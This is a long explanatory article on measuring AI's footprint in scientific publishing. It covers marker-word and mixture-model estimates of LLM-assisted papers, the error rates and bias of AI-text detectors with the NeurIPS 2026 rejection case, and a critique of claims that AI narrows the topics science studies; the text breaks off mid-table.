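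The team analysed 1,121,912 papers from January 2020 to September 2024. In the final month, the estimate for abstracts was 22.5% in computer science, 7.7% in mathematics and 8.9% in fifteen journals from the publisher of *Nature*. Some of this is error, because the estimates were already between 2.4% and 3.4% in November 2022, and ChatGPT was not released until the last day of that month. In mathematics, this error accounts for about a third of the estimate.

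These estimates are shares of sentences, so they can't be compared directly with shares of papers. If a language model rewrote half the sentences in half of all abstracts, 25% of sentences would be generated. The method is also largely insensitive to light editing. When the team had a language model proofread 1,000 abstracts in each field, the estimate rose by only about one percentage point.

### Why estimates for 2024 run from about 10% to 52%

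In *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, Gray (2025) compared existing estimates and concluded that around 10% or slightly more of papers from 2024 showed signs of language model use. Gray's own estimate, based on full texts in Dimensions, was 12%. The higher figures from Holzwarth and colleagues came later.

| Estimate for 2024 | Texts | What the figure measures |
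|---|---|---|
| 8.9% (Liang and colleagues) | Abstracts in journals from *Nature*'s publisher, September | Share of sentences |
| 12% (Gray) | Full texts in Dimensions | Lower bound on papers |
| 13.5% (Kobak and colleagues) | Abstracts in PubMed | Lower bound on papers |
| 22.5% (Liang and colleagues) | Computer science abstracts on arXiv, September | Share of sentences |
| 31% (Holzwarth and colleagues) | Abstracts in PubMed Central | Estimated share of papers |
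| 52% (Holzwarth and colleagues) | Full papers in PubMed Central | Estimated share of papers |

Much of the disagreement between these estimates comes from differences in what they measure. The lower bound of 13.5% and the estimate of 31% both cover biomedical abstracts and use the same list of marker words, so the change of formula probably explains most of the difference. The choice of papers may explain the rest, because PubMed Central's open-access collection contains many papers from publishers where Kobak and colleagues had found high rates, such as 21% at MDPI. The estimate rises from 31% for abstracts to 52% for full papers because a full paper counts if any part of it was written with help from a language model.

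Gray's 12% is a deliberately cautious estimate. Gray counted papers that contained at least two of eight marker words, such as "pivotal" and "valuable", and calculated the expected number by assuming that use of these words kept growing at the fastest annual rate recorded before 2023. On that assumption, about 849,000 papers from 2024 should have contained at least two of the words, but 1,580,000 did. As a check, Gray ran the same calculation on "red", "blue" and "yellow" and found an excess of 0.6% or less.

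The tighter formula also raises Gray's estimate. The highest estimate comes from counting papers with at least one of the words "additionally", "crucial" and "valuable". The expected share was about 33% and the actual share was 11.2 points higher, so at least 0.112/0.67, or 17%, of papers had help from a language model. That is still far below 52%, but Dimensions covers all fields, including law and history, where Gray found little growth in marker words.

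The mixture model is the method most sensitive to the choice of prompt and language model. Holzwarth and colleagues point out that two such analyses of computer science abstracts on arXiv in early 2024 gave estimates of 18% and 35%. The lower figure came from an earlier paper by Liang's team. The higher one came from Geng and Trotta, whose standard for LLM writing was a language model's response to a single revision prompt. Revising a text probably changes fewer words than writing a paragraph from an outline, so more revised abstracts would be needed to explain the same shift in word use. In the example of "crucial", if revised sentences contained the word 6% of the time instead of 10%, the estimate would double from 25% to 50%.

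Different methods can give different estimates for the same papers. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) examined the titles and abstracts of arXiv papers with a version of the mixture model and with Pangram, a commercial program that labels single documents. For computer science in 2025, the mixture model gave 28.2% for review papers and 18.9% for other papers, while Pangram gave 43.3% and 23.3%.

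They also tested both tools on computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, when the right answer was close to zero. Pangram flagged none, but the mixture model estimated that language models had produced 13.1% of the reviews and 1.9% of the other papers. Reviews evidently already contained many of the words that language models prefer. Elazar and Antoniak corrected for this with the Rogan–Gladen formula, which medical researchers use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

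$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{measured share} - \text{false positive rate}}{\text{recall} - \text{false positive rate}}$$

This is the equation for β again, with $p_{\text{human}}$ as the false positive rate and $p_{\text{LLM}}$ as the recall. If recall were perfect, a measured share of 35% among reviews would be corrected to (0.35 − 0.131)/(1 − 0.131), or 25%. Without the correction, much of the measured difference between reviews and other papers would have been an artefact.

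They also found that full texts do not always give higher figures than abstracts. When they ran Pangram on the full text of 430 computer science papers whose abstracts it had flagged, it flagged only 58% of them. Pangram classified each text as a whole, so human-written sections could outweigh a generated abstract. Holzwarth and colleagues looked for assistance anywhere in the paper, so each additional section could only raise the total.

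### Would human vocabulary have kept to its trend?

Every estimate based on marker words assumes that, without language models, authors would have used these words about as often as the earlier trend predicts. This assumption could fail because vocabulary might have changed anyway. People might also pick up words from AI-written text and use them in their own writing, which would make the estimates too high. If they instead avoid words that have become known as signs of AI, the estimates would be too low.

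*An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (Lee, 2026) provides the best test of ordinary drift, using 398,296 Korean abstracts from 2018 to August 2026. As a placebo test, Lee repeated the analysis on years before ChatGPT, when a sound method should find no effect. The false excess for sets of marker words never exceeded 2.9 percentage points, even four years past the end of the fitted trend, whereas the excess for 2026 was 33.0 points. Ordinary drift therefore cannot explain the shift in Korean, although changes in topic may contribute. When Lee kept only the words that three language models all classed as stylistic, the excess fell to 14.7 points, partly because a smaller set of words inevitably catches fewer abstracts.

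The same test is less reassuring for the estimates of Holzwarth and colleagues, which magnify any error in the trend. Their fixed set of 251 words gives 68% for all papers from 2025. If the trend had underestimated human use of these words by 2.9 points, the correct figure would be about 61%. For Britain, an error of that size would be larger than the whole excess, leaving no evidence of language model use. The Korean placebo tests can't measure the error in English, but they show why the worldwide estimate deserves more trust than the British one.

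There is good evidence that people copy AI vocabulary. Unscripted speech does not pass through a language model, so new words in it must come from the speakers. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) studied hundreds of thousands of hours of academic talks and podcasts and found that "delve" and similar words abruptly became more common after ChatGPT's release. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) examined 22.1 million words from unscripted science and technology podcasts and found that words language models overuse became moderately more common after 2022, while their synonyms showed no consistent change.

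Modest copying would lower the estimates but not overturn them. If it had raised human authors' use of "these" from the expected 33% of abstracts to 38%, the tighter bound would fall from 25% to 19% (0.12/0.62). Holzwarth and colleagues believe that copying is slower and weaker than direct editing, but they do not measure it. Their view is plausible for 2023 and 2024, but becomes less so the longer researchers read AI-assisted papers.

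Two other findings link the change in writing to language models, though neither rules out authors copying the models' style. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, compared natural-language-processing papers from before and after ChatGPT's release. They also had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 human-written passages, and found similar changes in wording in both comparisons, such as "enhance" in place of "improve". Lee found that in 2026 a plain Korean verb meaning "take a look at" appeared in 7.3% of abstracts that contained a rising marker word and in 12.7% of those that did not. There was no such difference in 2019. A language model that rewrites whole abstracts would produce this pattern, but so would authors who had fully adopted the new style.

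Authors' avoidance of words associated with language models is also well documented. Gray recounts that several studies in March and April 2024 publicised words such as "delve" as signs of ChatGPT. Geng and Trotta found that the best-known words then stopped spreading or declined on arXiv, while less well-known ones, such as "significant" and "additionally", kept becoming more common. Authors seem to have kept using language models but removed the conspicuous words.

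A marker word can also become less common because the models change. The Korean verb for "contribute" appeared in 11.9% of abstracts in 2025 and 7.8% in 2026. Lee had several models write abstracts for papers from 2019. An OpenAI model from 2024 used the verb in 77% of its abstracts, while two OpenAI models from 2026 used it in about 5%. A word list from 2024, such as the one Holzwarth and colleagues used, will therefore miss more and more AI-assisted text unless auditors update it.

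These methods barely detect light editing in Korean either. When two OpenAI models polished 100 real abstracts, the share containing the verb for "suggest" rose from 9% to 10% with one model and 11% with the other. When one of the models wrote abstracts of normal length from titles, the share was 27%. Because avoidance, outdated word lists and light editing all hide LLM use, the estimates probably still understate the share of authors who had any help. They are less reliable as estimates of heavy rewriting, because copying could inflate them.

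Lee's data also show how much the estimate for one collection depends on the formula. For 2026, the largest gap for a single word is 16.1 points, and the gap for a set of 47 words is 33.0 points. The tighter formula converts the 33.0-point gap into an estimate of 45%, and the full procedure of Holzwarth and colleagues gives 72.1%. An auditor who quotes one of these numbers should say which formula produced it.

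### What researchers report

Surveys provide an independent check on estimates based on vocabulary. Holzwarth and colleagues collected surveys about uses of language models that were likely to change a manuscript's text.

| When | Respondents | Use reported |
|---|---|---|
| July–August 2023 | 2,165 PubMed authors | 22% for writing or editing manuscripts |
| November 2023–April 2024 | 816 researchers | 43% for writing of some kind, 21% for drafting paragraphs from ideas |
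| March–April 2024 | 1,043 researchers, surveyed by the publisher Wiley | 38% for proofreading and editing |
| March–May 2024 | 5,229 researchers | 28% for editing a paper, 8% for a first draft |
| July–August 2025 | 341 to 557 people in academia, healthcare and other fields, surveyed by Wiley | Over 70% for writing assistance |

These figures rise along with the estimates for full papers, which were 19% in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025. They also suggest that the lower bounds of 12% to 14% for 2024 were well below actual use. Holzwarth and colleagues find the agreement reassuring, but it offers only rough support because surveys count people and the estimates count papers. If 30% of researchers used a language model on every paper and each paper had four authors who decided independently, 76% of papers would have involved a language model. On the other hand, someone who has used ChatGPT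 for one manuscript may not use it for the next. People who answer a survey about AI may also be keener on it than their colleagues, while those who think they used it improperly may not admit it.

Disclosures in papers can't replace surveys because they appear to miss most use of language models. Gray found that 1,551 of about 2.6 million articles from 2024 in Web of Science, or 0.06%, acknowledged using a language model. Even the cautious estimates put actual use above 10% at the time. Of the authors who disclosed their use, about 80% mentioned proofreading or editing and only 3.5% mentioned generating text. Gray suspects that authors are less willing to admit more controversial uses.

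### Who had the ideas

Words that suggest a language model was used do not show who had the ideas. The same words can appear whether an author asked a model to correct a finished draft or to invent the whole paper, and Gray states that word counts can't distinguish these cases. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) points out that researchers have long had help with their prose from mentors, professional editors and translators, and nobody took that help as evidence about who did the research.

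The mixture model's examples of LLM writing are paragraphs that a language model produced from outlines of human work, so every idea in them came from a person. A high estimate means that many sentences resemble those paragraphs. Word counts don't detect the reverse case, in which people take an idea from a language model but write the paper themselves, as the geologists did with their formula.

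## Judging whether a single document was written by AI

Word counts can show that a fifth of a year's abstracts had help from a language model without showing which ones. A conference that bans AI-written submissions has to judge each paper separately, so it needs a detector, a program that labels a single document or passage as human-written or AI-written.

### From likelihood scores to trained classifiers

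Early detectors exploited the way language models write, which is to pick a probable next word again and again. Such a detector runs a text through a language model and records how probable each word was, given the words before it. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, give the standard score, where $p_i$ is the probability recorded for the *i*-th of *N* tokens (words or pieces of words):

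$$H = -\frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_N}{N}$$

The score would be 0.69 if every token had a probability of one half, and 3.00 if every token had a probability of one in twenty. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is *e* raised to this score, or 2 and 20 in these examples. The detector labels texts with low scores as AI-written.

But some human writing is predictable too. In Al Ali and colleagues' Czech data, human texts from newspapers, magazines and books averaged 3.30, and GPT-4o's imitations of them averaged 2.14. Thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT, averaged 2.34. A cut-off of 2.72, halfway between the human and GPT-4o averages, would wrongly flag about 85% of those abstracts as AI-written. Newer detectors such as Binoculars try to adjust for this by comparing the probabilities that two language models assign to the same text.

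Trained classifiers learn from labelled examples. *How accurate is Pangram AI Detection on ESL?* (Emi, 2025) describes how the company Pangram trains its commercial detector. Language models write counterparts to human texts, matching their topic, level and tone, so the classifier can't rely on those features. The developers then find the human texts that most resemble AI writing, add them to the training set and retrain the classifier.

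It is unclear how much trained classifiers differ from likelihood scores. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) concludes that the classifiers largely pick up the same typicality that the scores measure, while Al Ali and colleagues found that current detectors of Czech text work well without it. Trained classifiers may also fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. Al Ali and colleagues trained a simple one on news, magazines and books, and it wrongly flagged about 1% of human texts of those kinds but 80% of thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT.

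### Why a verdict on one paper needs stronger evidence

Suppose 500 of 10,000 documents are AI-written, and a detector has a recall (called sensitivity in medical research) of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It correctly flags 450 documents and wrongly flags 95 of the 9,500 human-written ones, so about one in six flagged documents is human-written.

These errors do no harm to an auditor who only wants to know the share of AI-written documents. The detector flagged 5.45% of the collection. The Rogan–Gladen formula subtracts the false positive rate from this share and divides the result by recall minus the false positive rate, which recovers the true figure:

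$$\frac{0.0545 - 0.01}{0.90 - 0.01} = 5\%$$

The formula removes the 95 false flags from the total without identifying any of them, which is no help to the 95 authors. For a single flagged paper, the relevant calculation is Bayes' rule:

$$\text{odds after the flag} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{false positive rate}}$$

Here the odds that the document was written by AI are 1 to 19 before the flag. The flag multiplies them by 90, which gives about 4.7 to 1, or a probability of 83%. An editor who wanted to be 99.9% sure would need a detector with a false positive rate of about one in 21,000. To establish a rate that low, someone would have to test the detector on about 63,000 human-written documents and get no false flags.

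Pangram may come close to this standard for text written without a language model. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports false positive rates of one in 10,000 documents overall and one in 100,000 for arXiv papers. These are the company's own figures, but they have some independent support. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026), Pangram flagged one of 5,000 abstracts published in the journal PNAS from 2009 to 2018, though the true rate could still be as high as 0.11%.

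Pangram's recall is much less impressive. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 language models rewrite PNAS abstracts from outlines, much as Liang and colleagues did for their mixture model. Pangram classed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites as fully human-written, compared with 79.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the newest of the models. The test may even overstate Pangram's recall. The human abstracts came from a database that had replaced dashes with two hyphens, whereas the rewrites kept the models' own typography, which could have made them easier to detect.

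Such uneven recall makes the correction formula less reliable. When Pangram flags 10% of a collection, the true share is about 11% if the authors all used GPT-5 and about 49% if they all used Muse-Glimmer. Uneven recall also distorts comparisons between fields. Pangram missed 45.2% of the rewritten abstracts in the health sciences and 26.5% in the social sciences. If language models had rewritten half of the abstracts in both fields, Pangram would flag 27% in the health sciences and 37% in the social sciences.

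Retraining detectors on newer models helps, but there is still a trade-off between catching AI text and wrongly flagging human text. Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own detectors to flag only 1% of human abstracts as AI-written. A detector trained on Meta's earlier models caught only 3.8% of the abstracts rewritten by Muse-Glimmer. Running 23 detectors together, one for each model, caught nearly every rewrite but also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

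### The NeurIPS 2026 position papers

NeurIPS (2026), a leading AI conference, has published a detailed account of how it used Pangram to reject papers. Its position paper track, for papers that argue for a view, let authors use AI in their research, but they could use it in the writing only for copy-editing and similarly minor changes.

Pangram divides a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text. It flags a window if the probability exceeds 0.75, and the paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged. Of 969 submissions, 273 (28.2%) scored 100%. These papers may still include human-written text, because Pangram can flag a window that is only partly AI-written.

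The organisers found this figure surprisingly high, so they ran Pangram on papers from other years, another NeurIPS track and FAccT, a conference on the fairness and accountability of computer systems. FAccT papers have a similar style.

| Papers | Number | Score of at least 90% | Score of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 536 | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 971 | 42.7% | 28.2% |
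| NeurIPS datasets track, 2025 | 996 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2026 | 996 | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| FAccT, 2022 | 159 | 0% | 0% |
| FAccT, 2025 | 204 | 1.0% | 0% |

(NeurIPS gives the number of 2026 position papers as 971 in this comparison and 969 elsewhere.)

The 159 papers from 2022 are a negative control. They appeared before ChatGPT, so any high score would have been an error, and none of them scored even 50%. But zero errors in 159 papers is weaker evidence than it looks. The highest false positive rate *p* that would still produce this result 5% of the time is the solution of

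$$(1-p)^{159} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 1.9\%$$

Dividing three by the number of papers gives an approximation. At a rate of 1.9%, Pangram would wrongly flag about 18 of 969 human-written submissions. The PNAS test makes such a high rate unlikely for text written without AI. However, neither test included human-written text polished by a language model, and the NeurIPS policy allowed such polishing.

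NeurIPS then reran Pangram with windows of about 100 words, so that each flag covered less text. The share of submissions scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. Some of this fall occurred because Pangram missed more AI writing with the smaller windows. Ten position papers written by ChatGPT all scored 100% with the default windows, but only seven scored at least 90% with the smaller ones. That loss alone would have reduced 42.7% to about 30%, so many of the other papers that dropped below 90% probably mixed human and AI writing, although ten papers is a very small sample for this estimate.

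The organisers also took a 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT papers from 2022 and had GPT-5.5 edit, rewrite or replace it in various ways. Pangram flagged none of the passages after permissible uses such as proofreading, but flagged passages after clearly impermissible uses. This is encouraging, but zero flags in ten passages is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 26% for any one permissible use.

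The final decisions combined the scores from the smaller windows with other evidence.

| Decision | Score | Further condition | Submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection | At least 90% | None | 77 |
| Rejection | At least 80% | An author had several solo papers, at least one with such a score, or had another rejected submission | 79 |
| Rejection | At least 50% | The authors declared that they had not used AI, or declared nothing | 22 |
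| Request for evidence | 80% to 90% | None | 123 |

NeurIPS rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) without review. It requested evidence of compliance with the policy, such as version histories, for another 123 (12.7%). This group is different from the 12.7% of submissions that scored at least 90%.

The rule behind the 22 rejections is the hardest to defend. An author who truthfully declared no AI use faced rejection at a score of 50%, while one who declared some use would not be rejected below 80% unless other rules applied. False positives would therefore do the most harm to authors who had used no AI, and those authors had no ordinary right of appeal.

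For the other rejections, the chance of a false flag depends heavily on whether a detector's errors cluster within a paper. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) found that Pangram labelled about 3% of polished peer reviews as AI-written, and most of those reviews fit into one window. Suppose a polished paper has 20 windows, each with a 3% chance of a false flag. If the errors are independent, Pangram has less than a one in ten billion chance of flagging at least half of the windows. If the author's style affects every window in the same way, the chance could be as high as 3%.

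Saha and colleagues point out that their short reviews can't show which is closer to the truth. The negative control doesn't show this either, because NeurIPS published it only for the default windows. Still, scattered errors alone are unlikely to explain a score of 80% or 90%, so most of these rejections probably did involve substantial AI writing. Outsiders may no longer be able to check, because on September 30, 2026, Pangram retired the version that NeurIPS used.

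### Human text that a language model polished

Saha and colleagues tested five detectors on reviews with different amounts of AI involvement. They started with 3,499 human-written conference reviews from 2013 to 2017. For the harder part of the test, five language models wrote new reviews of some of the same papers, expanded a reviewer's main points into a full review, or polished an existing review. The team instructed the models to preserve the content when polishing, and discarded any review that grew by more than a quarter. The table gives the share of reviews that each detector labelled as AI-written.

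| Detector | AI-written from a basic prompt | AI-expanded from a person's points | Human-written, AI-polished | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 97.0% | 92.6% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| GPTZero | 96.0% | 89.4% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 72.1% | 63.1% | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| Log-likelihood | 46.0% | 30.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Binoculars | 21.6% | 14.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Pangram and GPTZero are commercial classifiers, and the other three are free detectors based on likelihood. The commercial detectors may have been trained on old reviews, so their measured accuracy on human text could be too high.

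Even a low error rate on polished reviews could produce many false accusations at a large conference. NeurIPS had over 75,000 reviews in 2025. If every reviewer had used a language model only for polishing, a 3% error rate would have meant more than 2,250 false accusations. The rate also depends on which model the reviewer used. Pangram labelled 0.5% of the reviews that GPT-5 polished as AI-written, compared with 5.5% of those that Alibaba's Qwen polished. GPTZero's rates ranged from 1.3% to 9.2% across models.

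Both commercial detectors also have a "mixed" label, and their error rates can depend heavily on how "mixed" is counted. Pangram classed 74.7% of polished reviews as human and about 22% as mixed, while GPTZero classed only 10.5% as human and about 86% as mixed. A conference that banned all AI use and relied on Pangram would miss about three-quarters of the polished reviews. Counting "mixed" as AI can also create more false positives. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both detectors on essays from before ChatGPT and found very low false positive rates for the "AI" label. Pangram's rate was much higher when "mixed" also counted as AI. GPTZero's rose only a little, but it increased about tenfold when the analysis also accepted lower-confidence labels.

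An "AI" label describes a document's wording, so a review can receive one even when a person made the judgments in it. Pangram labelled 92.6% of the expanded reviews as AI-written, although a person had supplied their main points. Saha and colleagues therefore suspect that many of the 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews that Pangram classed as fully AI-generated had substantial human input. When the team had models polish reviews with the paper attached or without the instruction to preserve content, the models often added points of their own without being asked, and Pangram labelled around 20% of these "polished" reviews as AI-written.

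Tests with other prompts and detectors have produced far higher false positive rates for polished text. *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025) discusses an experiment by Wang and colleagues on human-written letters. Before ChatGPT polished the letters, 97% to 100% were classified as human. Afterwards, 75% to 85% were flagged as AI, though only 15% to 25% with high confidence. A false positive rate for polished text therefore means little unless the detector, language model, prompt and threshold are reported with it.

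Deliberate rewriting to avoid detection lowers detection rates further.

### Bias against non-native writers

The best-known objection to detectors, raised in the first months after ChatGPT's release, is that they often mistake the work of non-native English writers for AI text. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for TOEFL, an English exam, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and 5.1% of the American ones. The paper's explanation was that people with a smaller vocabulary write more predictable text, which gets a low perplexity. An experiment described in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) supports this. The detectors flagged fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT enriched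 their vocabulary, and more of the American essays after ChatGPT simplified them.

However, writing in a second language doesn't always make text more predictable. Al Ali and colleagues found that non-native writers of Czech produced less predictable text than native schoolchildren (average scores of 3.48 and 3.19, respectively). They attribute this to grammatical errors, which make words less probable and are common in a language with so many endings. None of the three types of detector they tested was systematically biased against non-native writers.

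*Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison for English, tested 16 publicly available detectors on 41,743 American school essays. Most detectors were more likely to flag essays by students who were still learning English, but the effect was both statistically significant and substantial for only four. The most accurate detector's scores for English learners and other students differed by an average of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Detection therefore doesn't have to involve the kind of bias found in 2023.

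The evidence on commercial detectors supports the same conclusion, although much of it comes from the companies that make them. Emi reports that Pangram flagged none of the 91 TOEFL essays, which alone is consistent with a false positive rate of up to 3.2%, and eight of 25,021 non-native texts in total, or 0.032%. For texts of at least 300 words, Emi reports that Turnitin's false positive rate was 1.4% for non-native writers and 1.3% for native writers. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that Turnitin did find a significant gap between the two groups for shorter texts.

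Detectors' results on student essays are an imperfect guide to how they perform on research papers. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) used 135,389 documents by non-native writers from an academic editing service, each before and after correction by a human editor. For documents from before ChatGPT, the false positive rates of 13 free detectors ranged from 0% to 100%. Editing did not reliably lower the rate, which rose from 25.2% to 31.6% for Fast-DetectGPT and fell from 16.7% to 7.6% for a classifier called MAGE.

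These figures do not measure bias, because the data contain no comparable papers by native writers. The most extreme rates probably reflect badly chosen thresholds. Park and colleagues used the detectors without adjusting them, and the log-likelihood detector flagged 99.8% of the original documents. Saha and colleagues first set that detector's threshold using human-written reviews, and it then flagged none of the human-written reviews in their test.

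The 2023 result does not hold for the best current detectors when people write without AI, at least on the kinds of text with good evidence. A disparity may remain among authors who use a language model to improve their English. *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* (Pratama, 2025) tested GPTZero on 72 journal abstracts from before ChatGPT, half of them by authors in countries where English is not widely spoken. GPTZero flagged none of the originals. After ChatGPT or Gemini improved the abstracts' readability, it rated 25% of the non-native authors' abstracts as entirely AI-written, compared with 11% of the native authors'.

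That amounts to 18 abstracts against 8, and each original appears twice, once for each language model, so the difference could easily be smaller than it looks. It also isn't necessarily due to bias in the detector. A language model probably replaces more of the wording when a draft's English is weaker, in which case the polished version contains more AI-written text, but the consequence for the author is the same either way.

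## Measuring whether AI narrows what gets studied

Once an auditor knows which papers involved AI, they can compare them with other papers, starting with the range of topics covered. The best-known result is Hao and colleagues' finding that AI-augmented papers in the natural sciences cover a narrower range.

### Knowledge extent and entropy

Hao and colleagues gave every paper an embedding of 768 numbers, using SPECTER 2.0, a program trained on scientific papers and the citations between them. They then measured what they call knowledge extent:

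1. Draw 1,000 AI-augmented papers at random from one discipline.
2. Average their embeddings to find the centre of the sample.
3. Measure the distance from the centre to the farthest paper.

With $\mathbf{p}_i$ as the embedding of paper *i* and *n* as the number of papers, the formulas are

$$\mathbf{c} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{p}_i \qquad KE = \max_{1 \le i \le n}\lVert \mathbf{p}_i - \mathbf{c}\rVert$$

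The team repeated this 1,000 times, did the same for non-AI papers, and compared the medians. The data contain about 130 times as many non-AI papers as AI papers, and a larger sample is likely to include a more distant paper, so the samples must be the same size.

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers. Four non-AI papers at (−4, −3), (−4, 3), (4, −3) and (4, 3) have their centre at (0, 0). Each is 5 away from it, so their knowledge extent is 5. Four AI papers at (−4, 6), (−1, 6), (1, 6) and (4, 6) have their centre at (0, 6). The farthest are 4 away from it, so their knowledge extent is 4, which is 20% smaller.

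Knowledge extent depends almost entirely on the most distant paper. If the two inner AI papers both moved to the centre, the extent would still be 4, even though the papers had become more alike. Entropy can detect this kind of crowding. The accepted manuscript gives no formula for its entropy measure, but the standard one, Shannon entropy, uses the share of papers $s_j$ in each topic or region *j*:

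$$H = -\sum_j s_j \log_2 s_j$$

Four equally popular topics have an entropy of 2. If one topic has 70% of the papers and the other three have 10% each, entropy falls to 1.36, the same as for about 2.6 equally popular topics. The papers still cover all four topics, so knowledge extent might not change.

### What Hao and colleagues found

The median knowledge extent of AI papers was 4.63% smaller than that of non-AI papers. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of the over 200 sub-fields. If AI made no difference, it would be smaller in about half of the sub-fields by chance. Entropy was also lower for AI papers in every discipline.

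The team reports p-values below 0.001 for each discipline, but these add little because the test treats the 1,000 draws as separate observations. Drawing 10,000 samples from the same papers would have made the p-values even smaller without adding any evidence.

Timing could also produce a difference, because AI papers are mostly recent, while a random sample of non-AI papers reaches back to 1980 and so includes topics that researchers have since abandoned. Hao and colleagues found the same pattern among papers published since 2023, where both samples come from the same few years, and this is the best evidence against the timing explanation. The contraction also held in the 23.6 million papers that appear in both Web of Science and OpenAlex.

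The distance from a paper to the most distant paper that cites it was 3.46% larger on average for AI papers, which seems to conflict with the contraction. The team concludes that individual AI papers do not narrow the range of later work, so the contraction must have another source.

However, this measure uses distances from the cited paper, not from the centre of the papers that cite it. In the two-number example, if an AI paper at (0, 6) had ten citing papers, all at (0, 0), the measure would be 6 even though the citing papers were identical. AI papers could therefore score higher because many of the papers that cite them do not use AI. The result shows that AI papers are cited by slightly more distant papers, but it does not show that those citing papers are more varied.

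### Did science shrink by 4.63%?

Nobody appears to have published a formal reply to the paper as of early December 2026. The objections below are inferences from the paper's methods and data unless another source is cited.

The paper compares samples of AI papers with samples of non-AI papers. It does not measure whether science as a whole covers a narrower range of topics than it used to, or than it would have without AI. Yet the abstract states that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied by 4.63%", and the University of Chicago, where one of the researchers works, added the word "overall" when it repeated this claim in its summary.

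AI papers make up only 0.75% of the total, so they could hardly have such a large effect on the whole. Suppose they replaced 0.75% of a sample of non-AI papers, and that an AI paper could never be the farthest from the centre. The farthest paper would have a 0.75% chance of being replaced. If the next-farthest was 2% closer to the centre, the sample's knowledge extent would fall by an average of 0.015%.

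The share of AI papers is higher today. Castro-Torres and colleagues estimate that in 2024, among works that reported a method, 10.7% used AI in the physical sciences and engineering, compared with 2.8% to 4.4% in the other three domains. At a share of 10%, the same calculation gives a fall of about 0.2%. If AI papers add to the literature rather than replace other work, the outer edge stays roughly where it was.

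The counterfactual, what researchers would have studied without AI, is also missing. A chemist with a large dataset might have studied the same molecules with older statistical methods. In that case, AI papers would cluster around topics that researchers would have chosen anyway. To show that AI changed what people study, an audit would have to follow researchers or topics from before they adopted AI and compare them with similar ones that didn't.

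The 4.63% figure is a difference in distance from a centre. The paper calls this distance a "diameter", but it is closer to a radius. Volume shrinks faster than radius does. If a circle's radius shrinks by 4.63%, its area shrinks by 9%, and in a space with hundreds of dimensions the same change would remove almost all of the volume. The percentage is useful for comparing groups in the same embedding space, but it does not mean that researchers dropped about one topic in twenty.

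e-mc2.gr's *AI has supercharged scientists—but may have shrunk science*, a repost of a news story, correctly reports that AI papers covered 4.6% less territory than conventional studies. Physics World's *Using AI boosts scientific productivity and career prospects, finds study* (2026) wrongly attributes the result to a sample of 10,000 papers, which the researchers used only to draw a picture of the embedding space.

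### Do AI papers share topics or only methods?

An embedding reflects a paper's methods as well as its topic. In the two-number example, suppose the first number represents the topic and the second the method. Then the AI papers and the non-AI papers cover the same range of topics, from −4 to 4, and the AI papers have a smaller knowledge extent only because they all use the same method.

Something similar could happen in the real data. A paper that uses a convolutional neural network to find tumours shares much of its vocabulary with one that uses the same kind of network to find landslides. SPECTER 2.0 was also trained on citations, and papers that use the same AI technique often cite the same earlier work on it. The shared vocabulary and citations would both place AI papers closer together, even if their topics were as varied as those of other papers.

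The way the team found AI papers could make this worse. They picked papers for their similar wording and then measured how similar those papers were, which is partly circular. If their classifier misses AI papers that don't read like those in AI journals, the ones it finds will be more alike than AI papers as a whole.

Hao and colleagues got consistent results when they replaced straight-line distance with cosine distance, and when they compressed the 768 numbers to 135, which kept 90% of the variation. Distances between pairs of papers before and after compression had a correlation above 0.95. These checks show that the finding does not depend on which of the two distance measures is used or on the compression. But neither check removes the vocabulary of AI methods, and if that vocabulary separates AI papers from the rest, compression would probably preserve the separation.

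Two further tests would help. One is to delete the names of methods from titles and abstracts before computing the embeddings. The other is a placebo test that checks whether AI papers look narrower than papers that share a different technique, such as mass spectrometry, since any group of papers chosen for a shared method should look somewhat narrow. The team did compare AI with nanotechnology, but only for citations.

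### The pull of data

To find out why AI papers cluster, Hao and colleagues divided the papers they studied into 1,883 topics and looked for topic features associated with a high share of AI papers.

| Feature of the topic | Measure | Correlation with AI share |
|---|---|---|
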